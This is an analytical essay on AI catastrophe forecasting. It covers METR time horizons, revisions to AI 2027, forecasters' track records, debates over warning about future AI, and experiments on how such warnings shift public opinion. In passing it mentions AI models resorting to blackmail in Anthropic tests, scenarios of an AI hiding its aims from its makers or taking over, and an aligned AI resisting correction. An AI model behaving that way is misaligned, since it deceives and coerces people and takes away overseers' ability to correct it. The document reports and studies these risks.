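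In their reply, the forecasters acknowledged several mistakes, promised to fix most of them and paid the physicist a $500 bounty. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, called their forecast the best in the world and challenged others to do better. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their medians much, then edited this to say it plausibly would. The lack of a better forecast doesn't make any particular curve more likely, though it is fair to ask critics for one. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were themselves listing "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method. Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be, and different assumptions about the shape of the curve lead to vastly different dates.

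The 80% time horizon reached three hours in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). This is longer than any curve in the table gives for that month, and the steady 3.5-month doubling comes closest. The comparison is rough because METR (2026) had enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January. It is still strong evidence against the seven-month curve, but it doesn't particularly support the curve that reaches infinity.

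### What METR's time horizons measure

To calculate a time horizon, METR usually assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The people METR pays to do the timed tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But they lack the background knowledge an employee would have, and the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

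The latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The study added longer and harder tasks because models had nearly exhausted the old ones. The best public models reached time horizons of 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

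Kinniment and colleagues also tried tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. When asked to design new tests of AI ability, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks matter a great deal to *AI 2027*, because automating AI research involves choosing what to study as well as writing the code.

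The exact number of hours also deserves some suspicion:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. At 3.6 months per doubling, though, it would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months.
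- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early rapid doublings may reflect this quirk of the tasks.
- Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and had less effect on older models.

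These horizons may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real tasks inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons on the *AI 2027* curve were more than 110 times as long as either company's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if that gap stayed constant, AI's performance on real work would lag about 18 months behind its performance on the tests. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

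Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. These findings don't contradict METR's, since a model can be excellent at well-specified tasks and still do an employee's job poorly. But they suggest that 27 hours doesn't mean "three days of anyone's job".

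### Dates that moved both ways

The forecasters have changed their dates several times. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, but by early 2026 he expected that even coding would not be automated until 2029. The forecasters then moved their dates earlier. The table shows the median dates for the "automated coder" milestone, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

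| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Part of the April change came from new measurements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change may have been sensible, but it illustrates the physicist's point that much of the forecast is personal judgement.

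In August they added a method based on "uplift", how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. It assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 at the time, that the uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, and that the automated coder required an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This method avoids the question of how long a task has to be, but it still needs a reliable starting figure. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. The lowest figure from a METR study was 1.04, which would push it back to spring 2030. METR thought the study's figures were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

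Self-reports are not much more reliable. In an earlier METR trial that Newsroom America describes, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed.

The largest revision so far depends heavily on such evidence. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this at under 4%. They all now expect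 a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind this change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. An acceleration near the bottom of METR's range would have been far less surprising. Lifland and colleagues were right to respond to new evidence, but their forecast has moved by a year or more twice in one year and may well move again.

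### Who predicted recent progress best?

Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, has compared the forecasts of the main groups with what happened over the following 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception and were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18.

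The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, and Gary Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

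Forecasts of test scores and revenue were also too low. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July.

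Some of the forecasts Todd grades are his own, though he is open about his misses. A more serious problem is that many of the questions concern tests with checkable answers, the kind of work where AI has improved fastest. Other records are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people's forecasts for that year. They predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model got 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two, even though half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030.

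Some METR staff were surprised too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by one of them, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts. The post argues that AI agents would therefore probably succeed at more than half of 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026. The 27-hour result in November supports this prediction, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

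### Better at machines than at society

MIT Technology Review published a check of *AI 2027* against events on 9 December 2026. Newsroom America reports that the check found the scenario largely correct about AI's coding and hacking abilities, spending on data centres and the electricity that AI uses worldwide. Kokotajlo told the magazine that the scenario "feels roughly on track", with mathematics ahead of schedule. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

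Its social forecasts did much worse. The stock market had not risen 30%, and no crowd of 10,000 had protested against AI in Washington. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that forecasts had been good about the models but wrong about their social and economic effects, and that the promised productivity gains had yet to appear. Slow adoption would explain this, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Todd and most other forecasters had also expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, so people who underestimated the technology were often right about the economy.

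The scenario's most important claims have not yet been tested, because they concern 2027 and later. A good record on revenue and coding scores is a reason to take its next few technical steps more seriously, but it is little evidence that an AI would hide its aims from its makers, and even less that it could build a robot economy and release a plague. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, gives a 26% chance of a "fast year" of AI progress driven by automated research by the end of 2027, and a 6% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

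The Sable story gives no dates to check against events. Even *AI 2027*, which does, may become harder to check, because AI companies could stop releasing their best models if they find them more valuable as research tools than as products.

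## Is it misleading to warn about machines that do not yet exist?

Some critics think people shouldn't publicise warnings about machines that nobody has built. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began speaking about the dangers of AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute told readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on the harm AI already does.

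The journal *Nature* took the same side that June, in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and argued that they draw attention away from real problems. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later tested the claim about attention, called the distraction hypothesis, and rejected it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

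*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) challenged the researchers and executives who had just signed a public warning about extinction. It argued that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should have shut down their data centres at once, and it asked why the matter was urgent if they didn't believe this. The signatories could reply that a danger ten years away may need ten years of preparation, but they would then have to say plainly that they didn't mean ChatGPT. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), even the International AI Safety Report of 2026 judged that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control.

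### Big bang, low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered *Nature* twice, first with the centre's director in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and then alone in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The second title means that the more damage a failure could do (the "bang"), the less likely it needs to be for people to take it seriously (the "bar"). Price wanted a slogan that scientists would remember as easily as "correlation is not causation".

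Price argues that how much evidence we need depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Hospitals test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts accept some wrong acquittals to avoid wrong convictions. In his view, wrongly dismissing the danger of AI could lead to eight billion deaths, so people who want to set it aside need far stronger evidence than people who want to look into it. He thinks *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had that evidence.

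Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the true rate was about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests accepting a risk no higher than the accident rate of commercial flights, roughly one in 10 million. Even that risk isn't negligible, because a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people works out at an average of 800 deaths.

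The comparison with flying has a flaw, though. Airlines make about 36 million flights a year, so they can meet that standard and still have three serious accidents. A single extinction would be final, so the limit has to cover AI development as a whole. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, sees the same problem with the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. Each slightly better model may add so little risk that its benefits easily outweigh it. But a thousand models at one in 10 million each would carry a combined risk of about one in 10,000, and the principle doesn't specify whether to judge them separately or together.

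Price also has to explain where the probabilities come from. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that there is no standard method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe and each figure reflects one person's judgement. Price answers that people who manage risks often have only rough expert judgements and must still choose, because doing nothing is also a choice.

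A related objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm always counted, anyone could block anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Many of them come from the people giving the warnings, but less alarmed forecasters also give high numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a 6% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. If that estimate were a thousand times too high, the corrected figure would still be 600 times the airline figure.

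Price is right that this is enough to justify research, but it doesn't follow that it justifies a public alarm or a ban. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, research will have wasted little, while a ban would have deprived medicine and other fields of whatever they would have gained from better AI. By the reasoning Price applies to courts, a response that sacrifices more needs stronger evidence. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* adds that unknowns multiply the further ahead we forecast, which makes it impractical to plan around them. Brookings sensibly suggests that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on urgent harms, but that policymakers still learn what the existential danger is.

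### Five ifs in a row

Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering, argued in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014) that warnings about superintelligent AI deserve less attention. He asked readers to imagine someone listing the nightmares that might follow from faster-than-light travel. The list would be frightening, but it would be no reason to stop the research. This comparison is a good test for any speculative warning. Warnings about AI pass it more easily now than in 2014, because several companies are trying to build superintelligence. Known physics also appears to forbid faster-than-light travel, but nobody has found a law that forbids superintelligence.

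Winfield's better-known objection is that the danger depends on a series of conditions. He argued that there will be a problem if people build an AI equal to a human, if that AI fully understands how it works, if it then improves itself into a superintelligence, if the superintelligence starts to consume resources, and if nobody manages to shut it down. He called the risk "improbable", though not impossible. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted this argument in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* in 2017 and added that a failure at any point would prevent the catastrophe.

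Neither gave probabilities for the steps, and the strength of the objection depends on those probabilities. If the steps are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the odds of another, the probability of all five is the product of their separate probabilities.

| Assumption about the five steps | Chance that all five happen |
|---|---|
| Independent, 50% each | 3% |
| Independent, 90% each | 59% |
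| Linked: equal chances of a world where each step has a 90% chance and one where each has 10% | 30% |
| 50% for each of the first four, then 10% because people have become alarmed | 0.6% |

In the third row, each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance of all five happening is ten times what it would be if the steps were independent. Steps can be linked this way if, for example, nobody knows whether minds are easy or hard to engineer. If they are easy, several of the steps become more likely, so seeing the first one happen is evidence about the rest. In the last row, one step makes another less likely, because an AI that grabs resources frightens people into switching it off.

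Multiplying is still the right method. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the rule doesn't require independence, as long as the probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened. But the product covers only one route. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula with two:

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Here *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, *p*₂ that it takes over, *p*₃ that it is misaligned, and *p*₄ that an aligned AI still resists correction. If each is 50%, the chance of the misaligned route is 12.5%, and the chance of either route is 18.75%.

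Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Trump's early wins were evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

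However, one bad forecast doesn't discredit the method. A reader who had taken part in a forecasting tournament replied that the best forecasters there used the method all the time. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, uses a parody to show that it can also mislead in the opposite direction. In the parody, he calculates that if humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, it has a 63% chance of dying out within the century.

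Harms was answering a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and multiplied five probabilities:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

These are the chances that people build superintelligent agents, that ordinary training fails to align them, that better methods also fail, that no near miss leads to a shutdown, and that the AI can then kill or disempower everyone. Harms objected that the steps had hidden links and that the chain left out people using AI to kill, a risk the blogger had separately put at 8%. If the two dangers don't overlap, the total is over 10%.

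Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, suggests using the method to estimate the risk in two ways. The first estimates the chance of a particular chain of steps to catastrophe, which tends to give too low a figure because it leaves out other routes. The second lists ways humanity could survive and estimates the chance that all of them fail. This tends to give too high a figure because the list leaves out other ways to survive, such as rival AI systems holding one another back. Dung treats the results as a lower and an upper bound, but they are bounds only if the individual probabilities are about right, and those are still guesses.

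The blogger called a 2.6% risk insane and wanted the world to do much more about it. Winfield and Shermer treated "improbable" as a reason for calm, but even the 3% in the first row of the table is about 300,000 times Price's airline figure. The chain of ifs is a good reply to someone who is certain of doom, but it doesn't justify a decision to stop examining the risk.

### Why do details make a story more convincing?

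In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though any future with both events also includes the break. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the story easier to believe by supplying a reason for the break, but an added detail can never make a story more probable.

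Readers can make the same mistake with catastrophe scenarios. "AI kills most people" is at least as probable as "AI kills most people in mid-2030 with biological weapons, after a sham peace treaty", yet many readers will find the longer version more believable. Sceptics ask for this kind of detail. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* says scientists who warn of extinction must be specific about how it would happen, and Marcus has made the same demand. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote out several such stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* because people kept asking them "But how?". A forecaster can answer that question only by describing a mechanism, and the resulting story is improbable.

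In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky himself warned against arguing from stories. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and can't write "I don't know". He illustrated this with a hero whose weapon has a 30% probability of being a titanium Space Sword, a 20% probability of being an iron crowbar and a 45% probability of being a black discus. Storytellers also need a fight that the heroes might win, so films seldom show humanity suddenly dying out.

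Yudkowsky argued that disbelieving a story doesn't remove its influence. People who don't think *The Terminator* is a prophecy still ask whether smart computers "led to" nuclear war in it, as if it had happened on another planet. He caught himself doing this too, when he defended a character in a science fiction novel by saying the man had lost most of his hardware. Eighteen years later, he and Soares published the story of Sable. They say it isn't a prediction, but if his earlier argument is right, that disclaimer won't stop readers from treating Sable as a case they have seen.

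Films can mislead critics too. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that critics often attack film plots instead of the published arguments, most of which concern machines that are indifferent to people rather than hostile. Shermer's column, for example, describes the paperclip machine, whose goal is not to rule anyone, but then quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that AI dystopias give robots the ambitions of alpha males.

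There is still a good case for writing scenarios. Dung thinks people can probably judge a concrete story more easily than a general principle, and recommends examining many such stories. Concrete claims are also easier to correct. A physicist could find the errors in the *AI 2027* timelines because the forecasters had published their curves and code, and anyone can grade the predictions for 2025, which would be impossible with a claim as vague as "AI might be dangerous". But each story tests only one set of assumptions, so a forecaster who publishes just one gives it more prominence than its probability warrants.

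### What would an honest scenario have to label?

*Democratising Risk* asks scholars of extinction to state their factual and moral assumptions. For a scenario, that means at least separating what exists now, what continues a measured trend, what the writer has assumed, and how likely the writer thinks the scenario is, all of which *AI 2027* includes.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
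| An AI agent scores 38% on a test of basic computer tasks | Present fact | A published result in early 2025 |
| The world's AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year | Extrapolation | A measured trend in chip efficiency and an estimate of factory output |
| Enough better algorithms remain to make progress fifty times faster | Assumption | Estimates, with no comparable case |
| Agent-4 has the particular goals in the story | Probability of 10% or 20% | The forecasters' judgement, as Lifland recalled it in 2026 |

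Readers also need to know what event a probability refers to. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control, and a forecaster may give each a different number. Readers need to know the forecast's conditions as well. Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction *if* someone builds superintelligence, which is compatible with thinking that governments will prevent it. Finally, readers need to know what the number is meant to express. Axios observes that 10% can be an AI researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside the laboratory hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

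Writers can't put all this into every sentence without producing something like the Space Sword. *AI 2027* put much of it in footnotes and supplements, and Alexander's advice to treat the story as a fast case appeared in a separate blog post. Little of that reaches people who never open the scenario, as the *Inc* headline about AI ending humanity in 2027 shows. The date and its probability belong together in the opening lines, so that a journalist would have to deliberately cut one to quote the other.

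## What happens to people's views when they read about AI catastrophe?

Experiments can test how catastrophe scenarios influence people's views. Researchers randomly assign some people to read a warning about AI and others to read something else or nothing, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the text.

A warning could make people more afraid, or change what they think AI can do now, what they think it will be able to do one day, or which policies they support. One of these can change without the others. The complaint that scenarios misrepresent AI is mainly about beliefs, especially beliefs about what AI can do now.

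### How much do warnings raise the sense of danger?

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna reports an experiment on 1,200 Americans, carried out for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different article, and a control group read none. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it got out of control. The fearful version covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

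Readers then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale of 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised the ratings most and the hopeful one least. Among those who read the fearful article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing 1 was a third of the control group's. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which weakened its effect.

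Johanna asks people to treat the results with caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter added that each emotion had only one article, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three larger and better controlled experiments. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read a set of five headlines, with their opening lines, on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in content.

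The existential headlines probably did strengthen belief that AI would cause or be capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was small. On a five-point scale, belief rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, only about 3% of the range, and chance could easily explain it once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

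Longer texts may have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Another 800 people read neutral explanations of language models or of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. Hou and colleagues kept the answers of the 815 people who passed a reading test, 97 of them from the Doomsday group.

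The table shows average changes on five-point scales. The neutral column averages the changes in the four neutral groups, weighted by size.

| Question | Doomsday readers | Neutral readers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI's effect on society positive? | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| How far can testing make AI safe? | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |

Hou and colleagues tested only whether the Doomsday group's average changes differed from zero. Those changes should also be compared with neutral readers' changes, because some questions differed between the two surveys. For example, the later survey used more extreme statements about humans losing control of AI, such as that people might be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, but it also fell among neutral readers, by about 0.35 points for those who had read about language models. The drop among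 Doomsday readers therefore doesn't show that the warnings reassured them. Compared with the language-model readers, they became about 0.2 points more worried about losing control, though this difference is small for a group of 97.

The warnings may also have changed how people describe chatbots. Before and after reading, participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and an AI model counted the phrases that treated the chatbot as human, such as "the AI thinks". Participants who read the doomsday warnings used more of these phrases afterwards. The results were 2,671 times as likely if the number of phrases had changed as if it hadn't. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. Participants also described a different conversation the second time, which may have led them to use more of these phrases.

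Views also shifted after a live event, though its audience was much less typical. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after they heard Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

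These people had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone, and they started with a median estimate of 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Estimates from audience members who knew only a little about the subject rose by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who knew a great deal. The average estimate from the ten self-described experts fell by 4 points, but only two of them changed their answers. An argument plausibly has more effect on people who haven't heard it before, but there was no control group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if people who disagreed with Soares were more likely to leave early, the 6-point rise is too high.

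### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is that people have a limited amount of concern, so fear of extinction leaves them with less for harms such as biased software, false news and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi trace this worry to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, published before ChatGPT existed.

If the hypothesis is right, people who have just read headlines about extinction should be less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows how their ratings of those harms differed from the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

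| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause them, or be capable of it? | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 1% |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 22% |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 56% |
| How likely are they within ten years? | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 37% |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 71% |
| How much would they matter? | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 5% |
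| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 67% |

Only one of the seven differences goes in the direction the hypothesis predicts. It came close to the usual threshold for statistical significance even after the correction, but the third experiment, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if readers do come to see immediate harms as less important, the effect is tiny. The methods also differed slightly, since each person in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while everyone in the third rated all of them.

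People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that worries about existential warnings distracting people from immediate harms may be exaggerated, which is a fair conclusion about readers. But people can rate every danger highly on a questionnaire, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. We can't tell from the experiments whether discussion of extinction displaced discussion of other harms in either place.

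*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) did make people choose between messages. In October 2025, it tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 screens of four messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen, so they saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked fourth out of six.

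Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State. They want the public to demand rules for AI and fear extinction themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They attribute it partly to a reluctance to think about death and partly to people's poor grasp of exponential growth, which they think makes scenarios like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. Their test doesn't show whether either explanation is right, and weapons of mass destruction, a theme that also brings death to mind, did better than existential risk.

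They also go too far when they call existential messages ineffective. Everyone in the test saw a message, so the results can't show whether the one ranked last of six still persuaded people. The ranking also depended on wording, since a single line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Still, people who had to choose picked jobs and children, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction easily crowds out everyday worries.

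### Do films and frightening words have the same effect?

Critics often blame *The Terminator* for public fear of AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020. Some participants read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Others read a hopeful sentence, both sentences or neither. Participants also saw pictures of film villains (the Terminator and Ultron, from a Marvel film), personal robots, or the Siri and Alexa assistants, or no pictures.

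The experiment measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding it publicly and banning it. Average support was 2.50 among people who read neither sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, a difference that could be due to chance. The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but words and pictures had a larger effect together. Support was 2.22 among people who got the frightening sentence with the film villains, and 2.70 among those who got the hopeful sentence with Siri and Alexa. Outside experiments people usually hear both sides, and those who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to the average for those who read neither.

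In a 2018 study, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young examined science fiction and Americans' views on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaremongering. Young and Carpenter, who summarised the study for the political science site Good Authority, asked 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards.

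Neither the "killer robots" label nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had found the same about the label in an earlier survey, and concluded that people fear these weapons because of what they are, not what they are called. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among the keenest viewers. This fits the idea that fiction affects people who watch a lot of it, but people choose which films to watch, so keen viewers may have had different views to begin with. The reminder's effect is better evidence because the reminder was assigned at random, but the effect appeared only in one small group.

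Being asked about *The Terminator* is also different from watching it, and neither experiment tests the effect of seeing such a film or of growing up with many of them. They do show that a picture or a nickname isn't enough to turn the public against a technology.

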